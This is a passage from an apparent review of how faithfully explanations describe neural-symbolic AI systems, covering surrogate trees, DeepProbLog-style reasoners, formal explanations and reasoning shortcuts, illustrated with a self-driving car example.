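| Scene | Images | Network's action | Action under the rule |
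|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and a braking car in front | 380 | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 120 | Stop | Stop |
| Red light only | 30 | Go | Stop |
| Braking car only | 20 | Stop | Go |
| None of these | 450 | Go | Go |

The reasoner can derive the network's action in 950 of the 1,000 images, but in 380 of them it wrongly names the red light as the reason for stopping. The other 50 images are conflicts. An engineer can quickly find the fault from these, because they show the car running red lights when the road ahead is empty and stopping for braking cars when there is no light.

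Bennetot and colleagues attribute the mistake to a conflict between the network's features and its output, because they assume that the user's knowledge base cannot be wrong. In practice, the symbol may be wrong instead, for instance if the network gives a red shop sign a high red_light score but correctly drives on. The rule may also be incomplete, since it has no exception for a police officer who waves traffic through. Someone has to look at the image to find out which explanation is right.

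Some mistakes produce no conflict. If fog hides a red light, the network may give red_light a score of 0.1 and output "go". The reasoner then also derives "go" by a valid proof, and the car runs the red light. Such mistakes are likely to be common, because the network computes its symbols and its action from the same hidden features.

### Taking the knowledge base from the network

To close the gap, Bennetot and colleagues propose drawing the knowledge base from the network itself, so that it reflects what the network has learned. Doran and colleagues similarly mention rule extraction as a possible route to their own design. Bennetot and colleagues also require the symbolic part to improve the network. They would extract rules from one network and use them to constrain the training of another, and the reasoner would produce the final output.

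Their example is a network that writes captions for photographs. If the training photographs show old people on park benches more often than young adults, the network may learn to write "senior" whenever it detects a bench, whoever is sitting there. Bennetot and colleagues would first collect words that appear in similar contexts, such as man, teenager, boy and senior, which are all kinds of person. They would then train the network on copies of the photographs with the person masked out. Since nothing in a masked photograph shows what kind of person was there, the network should give all the words the same probability. For a list of J words with probabilities p, the penalty is

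C = Σ (p − 1/J)².

Suppose the network still gives a masked photograph of a bench a probability of 0.7 for "senior" and 0.1 for each of the other three words. The penalty is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27, and it would be 0 if each word had a probability of 0.25. Another penalty applies to the complete photographs, where the person is visible. It is the total probability of the wrong words divided by the probability of the right one. If "senior" is correct and has a probability of 0.7, this penalty is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. It pushes the network to give the right word a high probability when the photograph contains evidence for it.

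This would probably make better captions, but it is a weak example of a knowledge base that describes the network. The list shows which words are interchangeable but has no rule for how the network chooses between them. Bennetot and colleagues also describe filling the knowledge base "from the data", but a network can learn something other than the most obvious pattern in its data. In their example, the explanation is that the system recognized a person, that a person can be a man, a teenager, a boy or a senior, and that the system is confident this one is a man. The explanation doesn't include whether a bench played any part. The masked photographs would be better evidence of that, because they show directly what the network does when only the bench is left.

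Bennetot and colleagues believe that their option gives the most faithful explanation, but they report no experiment and leave the evaluation to future work. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, carried out a similar cycle on an image network. They queried the network for rules and retrained it under a corrected rule, but they read the symbols from its hidden features.

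### Extracting a decision tree

Rule extraction is much older than this dispute. Stan and colleagues define it as a method that leaves the network unchanged and returns a surrogate, which is a symbolic model that people can interpret and whose predictions approximate the network's.

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying the network. A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Each route from the first question to a decision can be read as a rule. The algorithm works roughly like this:

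1. It runs the network on a set of inputs and records the outputs. These outputs become the labels, even where they are wrong, because the tree has to imitate the network.
2. It tries out possible questions about the inputs and keeps the one that best separates the network's different outputs.
3. It sorts the inputs by their answers and repeats the search within each branch.
4. When too few inputs reach a branch, it generates new ones that fit the branch and runs the network on them. This is the advantage of having the network at hand, since a program that learns from a fixed set of examples has fewer and fewer of them to go on as the tree grows.
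5. It stops when nearly all the inputs in a branch have the same output, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

TREPAN's questions can also have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?" Such a question can replace several simple ones, but it takes longer to understand.

The 1,000 images can show how the tree's tests are chosen. Suppose the tree can test for red lights, pedestrians and brake lights. For simplicity, we can score each test by the number of images on which it alone would disagree with the network. The brake-light test gets 120 images wrong, namely those with pedestrians, while the red-light test gets 170 wrong and the pedestrian test 400. The tree therefore starts with brake lights. In the branch without brake lights it tests for pedestrians, and it then agrees with the network on every image. This tree describes the network correctly and reveals its fault.

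Now suppose that nobody thought to include brake lights among the possible questions. The best first question is then about red lights, and the next about pedestrians. The finished tree is "stop for a red light or a pedestrian", which is the same as the traffic rule.

For a network f, a surrogate s and N inputs x₁ to x_N, the formula for fidelity is

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where 1[...] is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Here the fidelity is (380 + 120 + 450) / 1,000, or 95%. Yet the tree's first question is about red lights, which the network ignores when it chooses an action. If an engineer edits the red light out of the 380 images that also show a braking car, the tree predicts that the car will go, and the network stops every time. On the edited images the fidelity is zero.

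An auditor who relied on this tree would also overestimate the network. The tree matches the traffic rule on all 1,000 images, but the network matches it on only 950. The tree's explanation leaves out the 30 red lights that the network ran.

Further queries could show the engineer that the tree was missing something. If the algorithm generated many images of red lights on empty roads, the tree's fidelity would fall. But the tree still could not include the missing feature, because none of its symbols stands for brake lights. Generating inputs is also much harder for photographs than for tables of numbers, where the program can fill in new values.

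Even the 95% figure means little without a baseline. On a motorway, the network might output "go" for 95% of the images. A surrogate that always outputs "go" would then have 95% fidelity without explaining anything.

A larger tree can reach higher fidelity but is harder to read. Stan and colleagues list this trade-off and instability among the main limitations of extracted rules and trees. Small changes in the data can produce a different tree. They also warn that a surrogate may need replacing when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same.

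### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) rejects this approach when the stakes are high. She argues that if a surrogate agreed perfectly with the original model, nobody would need the original. If it doesn't, it is wrong for some inputs, and a user who sees only the explanation can't tell which. She recommends using a model that people can read instead. She also disputes the common belief that this must reduce accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful named features.

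The brake-light network fits her argument well. The tree that tests for brake lights matches the network on every image, so it could replace the network, although anyone who read the tree would want to discard both. Only the tree without that test misleads people.

One objection to Rudin's recommendation is that a readable model is sometimes clearly less accurate, as Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found with their untrained classifier of façades. Images are also a difficult case, because a tree needs named features and somebody still has to train a network to find the red light. With tabular data, the loss of accuracy can be small. On a dataset about people's incomes, *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) reports an accuracy of 80.2% for a tree at most three questions deep, 81.4% for a neural network and 85.1% for XGBoost, which combines many trees.

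A surrogate is also useful to an auditor who can run a company's network but has no power to replace it. She can use the surrogate to find out quickly where to look, then check anything she finds by running the network again.

One can also argue that an explanation doesn't have to match the whole model. Doran and colleagues doubt that completeness is always desirable, and give the example of a doctor who simplifies a diagnosis for a patient. This is a fair answer to the claim that a perfect explanation would make the model redundant, because a short explanation can leave things out and still be true. However, it doesn't justify the tree that cites red lights, because the reason that tree gives is false, which is worse than being incomplete.

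Rudin's objection therefore holds against anyone who presents a surrogate's rule as the reason for a particular decision. It is weaker when someone treats the rule only as a hypothesis and then tests it on the network.

### REASONX: queries about a surrogate

State and colleagues built REASONX, which adds a reasoner to a surrogate tree. It turns each path through the tree into a set of linear inequalities and lets the user add more, such as a requirement that a person's age not decrease. A solver then finds the cases that satisfy all of them.

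The introductory example for REASONX is a small tree that classifies a cup of water by the room temperature T₁ and the extra warmth T₂ from a heater. The water is liquid if 0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100. Many explanation tools need a complete case, such as −10 degrees with 20 degrees of heating. REASONX can also start from the room temperature of −10 alone and derive that the water is liquid if the heater adds more than 10 but less than 110 degrees. It can also answer contrastive questions, which ask what would have to change to get a different decision.

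These answers follow logically from the tree. If the tree is a surrogate, they apply to the original model only as far as the two agree, as State and colleagues point out. A surrogate can imitate the model everywhere (global) or only around the case in question (local). State and colleagues tested trees up to three questions deep on five tabular datasets, all about incomes or credit.

| Dataset | Fidelity, global | Fidelity, local | Cases with a contrastive answer, local |
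|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92.1% | 94.6% | 100% |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 95.2% | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 92.1% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 99.1% | 80% |

On South German Credit, the global tree disagrees with the model about almost a quarter of the cases. The local trees disagree less often, but in 35% of cases they give no contrastive answer. State and colleagues attribute such failures to samples drawn so close to the original case that none of them gets a different decision. Deeper trees are slightly more faithful, but their rules are longer. On Adult Income, going from three levels of questions to five raises the global tree's fidelity from 92.1% to 94.8%.

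On Adult Income, the surrogate approximated XGBoost rather than a deep network, but the problem of interpretation is the same. State and colleagues compared the surrogate with a tree trained directly on the data, for one person whom both models placed in the group earning over $50,000. The explanation from the directly trained tree was a high capital gain and an age above 20. The explanation from the surrogate was a high capital gain and an education level of at most 12.5. State and colleagues conclude that XGBoost uses education here, but a surrogate cannot establish this. Limited schooling would be a strange reason to predict a high income, and the condition may only record which branch of the tree the person was on.

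REASONX tests its contrastive rules in a better way, by running the original model on cases that satisfy them. One rule for the same person predicted an income of at most $50,000 if the capital gain were no more than 4,243.5, within stated limits for the other features. XGBoost agreed in an estimated 99.8% of such cases. Because this result comes from XGBoost itself, it is much stronger evidence of how capital gain affects the decision than the overall fidelity of 92.1%.

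State and colleagues also compared REASONX with two established tools on this dataset. DiCE, which generates contrastive examples, found one for every person. REASONX found one for 96%, but its examples were much closer to the original cases, at an average distance of 0.05 to 0.07 compared with 0.82 to 1.04 when neither tool had extra constraints. ANCHORS, which searches for a rule around a single case, found a rule for every person. The rules from REASONX were more precise, at 96% to 99% compared with 89% to 93%, but it found one for only 70% to 92% of people. The comparison somewhat favors REASONX, because it gives no rule where its tree's prediction is uncertain or differs from the model's, and those are probably the harder cases. Still, it is sensible for a surrogate to give no rule in those cases.

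### Rules justified by an ontology

*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) combines extracted rules with outside knowledge. The network takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and predicts whether it causes mutations. A learning program then searches for descriptions that fit the molecules the network classifies as mutagenic, such as "contains a ring of size five". An ontology, a knowledge base of classes and their relations, supplies the proof that a given molecule fits the description. In this example, the proof is that the molecule contains a particular ring, that this ring is a hetero-aromatic ring of size five, and that every such ring is a ring of size five.

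They measure reliability with a score they call "fidelity", which differs from the usual measure of that name. A separate program, GNNExplainer, marks the part of the molecule that seems to influence the network's decision most. Fidelity here is the share of the atoms and bonds cited in the proof that lie within the marked part. They assume that GNNExplainer is right about the network, so any error it makes would affect the score.

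Their rules did well by this measure, with averages between 0.81 and 0.99 depending on the group of rules. Fidelity in the usual sense was much lower. The rules that describe whole molecules predicted the network's classification only 56% to 59% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing, since the two classes were equally common. The best group, which describes the parts that GNNExplainer marked in mutagenic molecules, reached 77%. One rule is that a molecule contains carbon. Every molecule did, so the rule can't explain why the network classified one as mutagenic and another as harmless.

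The score may be more useful as a warning that the network is wrong. It averaged 0.96 for molecules that the network correctly called mutagenic and 0.66 for those it wrongly called mutagenic. There were only 29 such errors, and Himmelhuber and colleagues say that the difference may not be enough to identify a mistake.

### NEURON: medical knowledge in the explanation

Systems with a language model can present such knowledge as fluent text, which makes it harder to tell where the description of the predictive model ends and the added knowledge begins. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) used intensive care records to predict which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. It supplemented 18 clinical features with information from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that arranges medical terms in a hierarchy. With this addition, the area under the curve rose from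 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 across four types of model. The area under the curve is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

To explain a prediction, NEURON first uses SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed. A language model then writes a report from these contributions, the patient's values and notes, the relevant SNOMED terms and a list of clinical thresholds. In a published example, the report lists reduced urine output and low oxygen among the risk factors and adds that the low oxygen is probably due to fluid in the lungs. This may explain the patient's condition very well, but the added diagnosis comes from medical knowledge. Nothing shows that the predictive model used the same connection, so the objection by Bennetot and colleagues applies here almost unchanged.

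Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a second language model score the reports and a plain text version of the SHAP results, over 30 repeated runs.

| Criterion | SHAP text | NEURON report |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The main result is the higher average, but faithfulness accounts for less than 1% of the difference. The second language model scored faithfulness only by judging whether the text matched the contributions it was shown, and it could not check how the predictive model reached its output.

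The reports also leave out part of what improved the predictions. NEURON represents the SNOMED hierarchy partly as lists of numbers, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues merge into a single item because nobody could interpret the numbers individually. They report that the text covers 94.2% of the main SHAP contributions, but this figure excludes the lists.

The language model also produced false statements. In some runs, a smaller model wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed that the patient was not. Larger models were more reliable, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues still recommend using the reports alongside SHAP rather than in place of it. They have not yet tested the reports with clinicians.

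## A reasoner that decides from the network's outputs

If the reasoner makes the decision, its derivation is part of the decision path. In this design, the car's network only scores red_light and pedestrian, and the reasoner applies the rule to those scores to choose an action. The network has no output for "stop", so the car couldn't make a decision without the reasoner. But reasoners handle uncertain scores in different ways, so two systems with the same network and the same rule can perform different calculations and need different explanations.

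### How DeepProbLog reaches an answer

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced what is probably the best-known system of this kind. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. A ProbLog program for the car would be:

0.9 :: red_light
0.2 :: pedestrian
stop ← red_light
stop ← pedestrian

The two rules share a conclusion, so it holds if the conditions of either rule are met. The program doesn't need a rule for when the car may go, because anything it cannot derive counts as false (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*). In ProbLog, a programmer writes the two probabilities by hand or fits them to data. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network, and keeps the rest of the language.

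To answer a question, such as whether the car should stop, DeepProbLog goes through four steps:

1. It collects the facts and rules that the question depends on. When it reaches a neural predicate, it runs the network on the image and uses the scores as probabilities.
2. It rewrites the collected rules as one formula, here stop ⇔ red_light ∨ pedestrian.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.
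4. It evaluates the circuit from the bottom up.

The result is the probability of the answer q, which Manhaeve and colleagues define as

P(q) = Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ].

This is the same sum as in the semantic loss, taken here over the cases in which q holds. For "stop", the sum is again 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92.

The same circuit can also be used to train the network without labels for the symbols. It gives the rate at which the probability of stopping changes with each score, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for red_light and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for pedestrian. If the correct action for an image is "stop", training raises both scores, but pushes red_light up more strongly. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network this way to read handwritten digits, using pairs of digits labelled only with their sum. The method saves a lot of labelling, but the network learns about red lights only through their effect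 on the correct action, so red_light may come to represent something other than a red light.

### What an explanation of the stop can cite

An explanation can cite the single most probable case, every case with a red light, or the whole sum. The literature on probabilistic logic calls the first the most probable explanation, meaning the most likely assignment of truth values given the answer. For the car, this is "a red light and no pedestrian", which contributes 0.72 of the 0.92, or 78%.

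This explanation is misleading as well as incomplete, because it suggests that the absence of a pedestrian helped stop the car. Under the rule, a pedestrian would have been another reason to stop. If the pedestrian score rose from 0.2 to 1, the probability of the cited case would fall from 0.72 to 0, while the probability of stopping would rise to 1.

The explanation "Because there is a red light" avoids this mistake, since it covers both cases with a red light, with and without a pedestrian. But the reasoner also added the remaining 0.02 before choosing an action, so a complete description of how it decided must include the whole sum.

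Any finer breakdown read from the circuit depends on how the program compiled the circuit. A circuit that starts with the red light computes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, which seems to give the pedestrian 0.02. One that starts with the pedestrian computes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, which seems to give the pedestrian 0.20. Both totals are 0.92, but the apparent split depends on the order, so an explanation that divides the credit should include the order used.

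People can easily read the whole sum when there are two symbols, but it soon becomes too long in larger problems. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) points out that two digits can add up to 13 in six ways, while two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways. Each further digit multiplies the number of options by about ten. A usable explanation of such a decision has to leave out most of the terms, and it can do so honestly by stating how much of the total it covers, as in "a red light accounts for 0.90 of the 0.92".

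Even a shortened explanation of this kind cites something that was used in the decision. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, requires the rest of a model's computation to depend on its readable values, so that changing one of them affects what follows. The red_light score meets this requirement, because changing it from 0.9 to 0 lowers the probability of stopping to 0.20 and the car goes. In the network trained with a semantic loss, the same change had no effect on the action.

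### Keeping only the best proofs

The whole sum can also be too long for a computer to calculate. *NeuPSL* (2022) notes that exact inference in ProbLog, and so in DeepProbLog, is generally feasible only for problems of small or moderate size. *Scallop* (2023) introduced a programming language that can limit the work by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion. A proof here is a set of facts enough to derive the conclusion, and its probability is the product of those facts' probabilities.

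The car has two proofs of "stop": red_light, with probability 0.9, and pedestrian, with probability 0.2. If k is 1, Scallop keeps only the red_light proof and computes 0.90. If k is 2 or more, it keeps both and computes 0.92, because it counts their overlap only once. *Scallop* recommends a k of 3 as usually good for both speed and learning.

The approximation can change the decision when many weak proofs support the same conclusion. Suppose the camera films a foggy street without traffic lights, and the network gives each of six blurred figures a score of 0.2 for being a pedestrian. If the scores are independent, the probability that at least one is a pedestrian is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 0.74, and the car should stop. If Scallop kept only three proofs, it would compute 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, and the car would go.

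A list of those three proofs faithfully explains what Scallop did, because the other three had no influence on the 0.49. It would be wrong to present the whole rule as the basis of the decision, because Scallop did not apply the whole rule. If DeepProbLog computes 0.74 from all six figures and then displays only the best three proofs, its explanation is incomplete, even though the text may be identical to Scallop's.

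Dropping proofs also affects what the network learns. With a k of 1, the pedestrian score has no effect on the result for the original image, so training on that image doesn't adjust it. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that keeping only the best proofs significantly reduces performance, and that the best proofs are hard to find when the network is unsure. *Scallop* reports that this method often performs best, but it mainly compares it with the language's other built-in methods, some of which are much cruder. One of these replaces "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum, and gives the car a score of 0.9 for stopping, which is not a true probability. Its decisions are very easy to explain, because the result is always the score of a single fact or one minus that score.

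A reasoner can sometimes leave the sum unfinished without changing the decision. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that keep a guaranteed lower and upper bound on the exact probability and halt when the two are close enough. For the original image, such an algorithm could begin with the red light, which puts the probability of a stop between 0.90 and 1.00, enough to decide. The explanation "The red light alone makes a stop at least 90% probable" would then describe everything the reasoner had used, and the full rule would lead to the same action. In the fog, three figures would give a range from 0.49 to 1.00, so the algorithm would have to continue. The fourth would raise the lower bound to 0.59, enough for a stop.

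### Deciding from the most probable case

Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning also use the rule at decision time, but they don't add up cases. Marconato and colleagues describe both as first deciding which symbols are true and then searching for an action that fits. When the symbols are independent, the most probable case has every symbol with a score above 0.5 true and the rest false. For the original image, red_light is true and pedestrian is false, so the car stops.

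In these systems, the explanation "red_light is true and pedestrian is false, therefore stop" includes everything the reasoner did. However, the systems discard the uncertainty in the scores before applying the rule. In the fog, each of the six figures is probably not a pedestrian, so the most probable case is an empty road, and the car goes.

| How the reasoner uses the scores | Red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2 | Six figures at 0.2 each |
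|---|---|---|
| Sum over all cases (DeepProbLog) | 0.92, stop | 0.74, stop |
| Best three proofs (Scallop) | 0.92, stop | 0.49, go |
| Minimum and maximum (option in Scallop) | 0.90, stop | 0.20, go |
| Most probable case (Logic Tensor Networks, abductive learning) | Stop | Go |

Marconato and colleagues point out that such designs all agree with ordinary logic when the network's prediction for every symbol is certain. They differ when predictions are uncertain. An investigator who wants to know why the car drove on through the fog therefore needs to know which of these calculations it used, as well as the rule.

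She also has to separate the decision from the training. During training, Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A common fuzzy version of "or" combines degrees of truth a and b into a + b − ab. For 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.92, which matches the probability only because the two symbols are independent. The same formula gives "red_light or red_light" a value of 0.99, although it means the same as red_light, which has a value of 0.9. Reporting 0.92 as the car's confidence would describe a calculation from training, because the system uses the settled truth values when it decides.

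Abductive learning applies the rule in reverse during training. If the right action is "stop" but the network has found neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the program looks for the smallest change to the network's outputs that would make the rule require a stop. It then trains the network using the changed outputs as the correct labels. Adding a red light and adding a pedestrian are equally small changes, so the program cannot determine from the rule which one was really there.

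Logic Tensor Networks have a further weakness when the most probable truth values contradict the knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base also contains a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and the network gives each color a score of 0.6. The most probable case, in which the light is both colors, breaks this rule, but the system still selects an action. A proof of that action would start from facts that cannot both be true. A system that sums over permitted cases excludes this case.

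### When a neural network replaces the reasoner

Van Krieken and colleagues avoid the long sum by training a second neural network, the prediction network, to estimate the answer directly from the scores. They generate its training data with the rule. For the car, a program would draw random scores, such as 0.9 and 0.2, draw a case with those probabilities, and apply the rule to find the action. It would then train the network to predict that action from the scores. The rule would require a stop in 92% of the cases drawn with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so the network's output for "stop" should approach 0.92.

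The rule shapes this network during training but isn't used when the network makes a decision. Only weights and hidden features now connect the scores to the action. A proof from the rule describes the calculation that the network learned to imitate, so the objection to surrogates applies again, even though here the rule came before the network.

A-NeSI can also make its final decision without the prediction network. In this mode, which van Krieken and colleagues call symbolic prediction, the system takes the most probable symbols and applies the rule to them. They compared the two modes on adding handwritten numbers. DeepProbLog, which computes the sum exactly, ran out of time at four digits.

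| Digits in each number | Correct sums, rule decides | Correct sums, prediction network decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.66% | 97.66% |
| 2 | 95.96% | 95.95% |
| 4 | 92.56% | 92.48% |
| 15 | 75.90% | 54.66% |

Both modes start from the same digit scores, so the accuracy gap of 21 percentage points at 15 digits means that they give different answers to at least 21% of the problems. For those problems, a proof that adds the most probable digits would reach a different sum from the prediction network's. The two modes are almost equally accurate with up to four digits, but this doesn't establish that the network adds the way people do on paper.

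The gap depends on the task. When van Krieken and colleagues had the system check whether a nine-by-nine grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku, the rule was right 62.15% of the time and the prediction network 62.25%. The network only had to judge whether two digits were different, and the system combined many such judgments. Marra and colleagues warn that users have to assess how good such approximations are for their task and inputs.

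Engineers can keep the proof and much of the benefit by using the prediction network to train the first network quickly and then letting the rule make the decisions. In the tasks that van Krieken and colleagues studied, the prediction network could not in principle outperform the rule. An A-NeSI system's proofs describe its decisions only when the rule makes them, so readers need to know which mode the system uses.

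A-NeSI can include a third network, the explanation model, which takes the answer and the scores and produces a likely case. An optional symbolic filter removes cases that don't fit the answer. If two digits add up to 13, for example, it rules out 0 to 3 for the first digit, because the second would have to be greater than 9.

The filter guarantees that an explanation fits the answer, but the prediction network may have reached that answer in another way. Suppose the network wrongly outputs "stop" when the scores for red_light and pedestrian are both 0.1. Under the rule, the probability of stopping is only 0.19. But every case that fits "stop" contains a red light or a pedestrian, so the explanation model has to name at least one of them. Its explanation is then a valid derivation of a decision that the reasoner would not have made. Van Krieken and colleagues leave to future work whether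 the explanations are helpful, and the thesis *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) claims only that the network can explain simple decisions.

### The part of the decision before the proof

Even an exact reasoner starts from the scores it receives. Manhaeve and colleagues designed DeepProbLog so that the network and the logic are black boxes to each other. The reasoner gets the 0.9 for red_light without any record of the pixels or hidden features that produced it. If a red shop sign had received the same score, the proof would be identical.

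Marra and colleagues identify this limit in explanations that are faithful only to the symbolic computation. They regard such systems as interpretable by design only if the reasoning is not too complex and the network's symbols have the meanings intended by the people who wrote the rules. They suggest investigating the network with other tools, such as methods that trace which internal parts contribute to an output.

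Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They look for a set of input features that is sufficient for the decision, so that any input with the same values for those features leads to the same decision. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would lose this guarantee. They build the set by working backwards from the decision, first through the reasoner and then through the network.

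For the car, the first step takes red_light as true and pedestrian as false. The car's decision is to stop, so a solver assumes that it goes and searches for a minimal set of symbols that contradicts this. The rule permits "go" only if there is no red light and no pedestrian, so red_light alone contradicts the assumption. The solver drops pedestrian, so the explanation doesn't have to cover how the network scored it.

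In the second step, a program that verifies neural networks looks for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees red_light is true. It goes through the pixels one by one and drops those the guarantee doesn't depend on. The explanation might be "as long as these pixels around the traffic light stay the same, the car stops, whatever the rest of the image shows."

Other decisions need more than one symbol or have more than one explanation. The car goes only if the red-light and pedestrian symbols are both false, so explaining that decision means explaining both. The pixels that rule out a pedestrian anywhere on the road might cover much of the image. If there is a red light and a pedestrian, either one is enough to stop the car, and the method can return an explanation that leaves out the other.

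The method assumes that each symbol comes from a separate input, such as its own small picture. The car doesn't meet this assumption, because its network scores both symbols from one camera image. The set of pixels would still guarantee the decision but might no longer be minimal. An engineer could separate the inputs by cutting the image into one region for the traffic light and another for the road.

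### Testing the two-step method

Paul and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of tasks, with Scallop as the reasoner. In the first, the system decided whether one handwritten binary number is greater than another. For 000 and 101, the explanation needs only the first digit of each, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The method discards the other four digits before it examines any pixels. The second kind of task was to check whether a string of handwritten digits fits a pattern.

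The third task was to find the length of the shortest path through a maze of 25 cells, in which a player has to reach a flag without touching eight ghosts. The input was an image of 10,000 pixels. For comparison, Paul and colleagues also applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to the complete neural-symbolic system and to an ordinary neural network trained on the same task.

| Method of explanation in the maze task | Cells cited, average | Pixels cited, average | Time per explanation |
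|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, guarantee for all images | 17.8% | 16.2% | 8 min 13 s |
| Two steps, guarantee only for similar images | 17.8% | 10.3% | 10 min 4 s |
| Two steps, with SHAP for the network | 17.8% | 17.3% | 1 s |
| SHAP on the complete neural-symbolic system | 100% | 4.6% | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on an ordinary neural network | 100% | 70.4% | 5 min 14 s |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step, which reduces the 25 cells to between four and five on average. SHAP selected the fewest pixels when applied to the complete system as a black box, but they were scattered over every cell and the computation took almost 21 hours. Paul and colleagues say these explanations make no sense, which is a judgment about plausibility. A better argument for their method is that its first version comes with a proof that no change to the other pixels can alter the answer if the selected ones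 stay the same. SHAP has no such guarantee, whether it is applied to the whole system or only to the network.

The comparison with the ordinary neural network is less informative because that network was much larger and had 89.15% accuracy on the test mazes, compared with 100% for the neural-symbolic system. The difference in the explanations may therefore have several causes.

The guarantee was practical to compute because the networks were tiny. In the maze, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 nodes classified each cell. For the handwritten digits, two layers of ten nodes were enough. The ordinary networks in the comparison were too large for the verification program to handle in a reasonable time, and a network that finds red lights in street scenes would probably be too large as well. An engineer could still use the first step to find which symbols need an explanation, and then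 use a method without a guarantee for the second.

An image can also have more than one minimal set of pixels. If the program goes through the image from top to bottom, it drops the upper pixels first, and most of the explanation ends up near the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore drop dark pixels and pixels near the edge first, so that the remaining ones are more likely to lie on the digit or figure. They report that this improves the quality of the explanations. It makes them easier to recognize but not more faithful, because every minimal set guarantees the same decision.

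Another difficulty is that the definition treats every symbol as either true or false. In the fog, each of the six figures would count as absent, and the explanation would be for why the car goes, whereas DeepProbLog would add up the probabilities and stop the car. For a reasoner that works with probabilities, the guarantee applies only to a simplified version of the system, which can make a different decision when the network is unsure.

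A sufficient set also leaves out steps that the system performed. In the maze, the network classified all 25 cells and the reasoner searched for a path among them, but the explanation lists only the player, the flag and the ghosts that matter. The explanation is a claim about what the decision depends on, and anyone can check it by changing the other pixels and running the system again.

The pixels can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the reasoner's proof. If the set of pixels that guarantees red_light traced the outline of a person, the engineer would have good reason to doubt that the symbol stands for a red light.

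## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrongly assigned symbols

Engineers usually train DeepProbLog and similar systems only on the correct actions, so the network can give its symbols any meanings that lead to those actions. It can therefore learn reasoning shortcuts, such as a red_light symbol that responds to people.

If a car's network has learned to activate red_light for pedestrians, the car may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light and no pedestrian. This explanation correctly identifies the symbol that determined the output, but it misdescribes the scene because the symbol's name doesn't match what it detects. A better reasoner would not help, since the reasoner applied its rules correctly.

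### Why correct actions don't fix the meaning

Marconato and colleagues distinguish between true symbols, which describe what is in the scene, and learned symbols, which the network outputs. In the example, the true symbols are a pedestrian and no red light, and the learned symbols are the reverse. A map α gives the learned symbols for each combination of true ones. In a correct network, α leaves every combination unchanged. If β is the rule that turns symbols into an action, the network gets all its training examples right when

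β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

A reasoning shortcut is a map that satisfies this condition but changes at least one combination. The theory assumes that each image has one correct set of symbols and that these symbols determine the action.

More images of pedestrians don't solve the problem. Each one has the label "stop", and a network that outputs a red light instead of a pedestrian also gets that label right. In general, if the rule gives the same answer for two combinations of symbols, changing a correct network to output one in place of the other doesn't change any answer. The training loss therefore stays the same, even with unlimited images.

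With no other restriction on the network, a rule determines what the symbols mean only if it gives a different answer for every combination of their values. The car's rule has only two answers, "stop" and "go", for four combinations, so more than one map fits. If the car instead had to output the number 2 × red_light + pedestrian, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, exactly one map would fit.

Switching to another reasoner doesn't help much either. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning give the same result whenever the network is certain of its symbols, so a shortcut that assigns definite symbols in one also exists in the others.

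A network can also learn a mixture of shortcuts. For a pedestrian, it might give a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only", and the car would still be certain to stop. If the reasoner adds up probabilities as DeepProbLog does, every such mixture is made up of maps that each assign definite symbols and give the right answers, so a task with no definite shortcuts has no mixed ones either.

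### Counting the maps for the car

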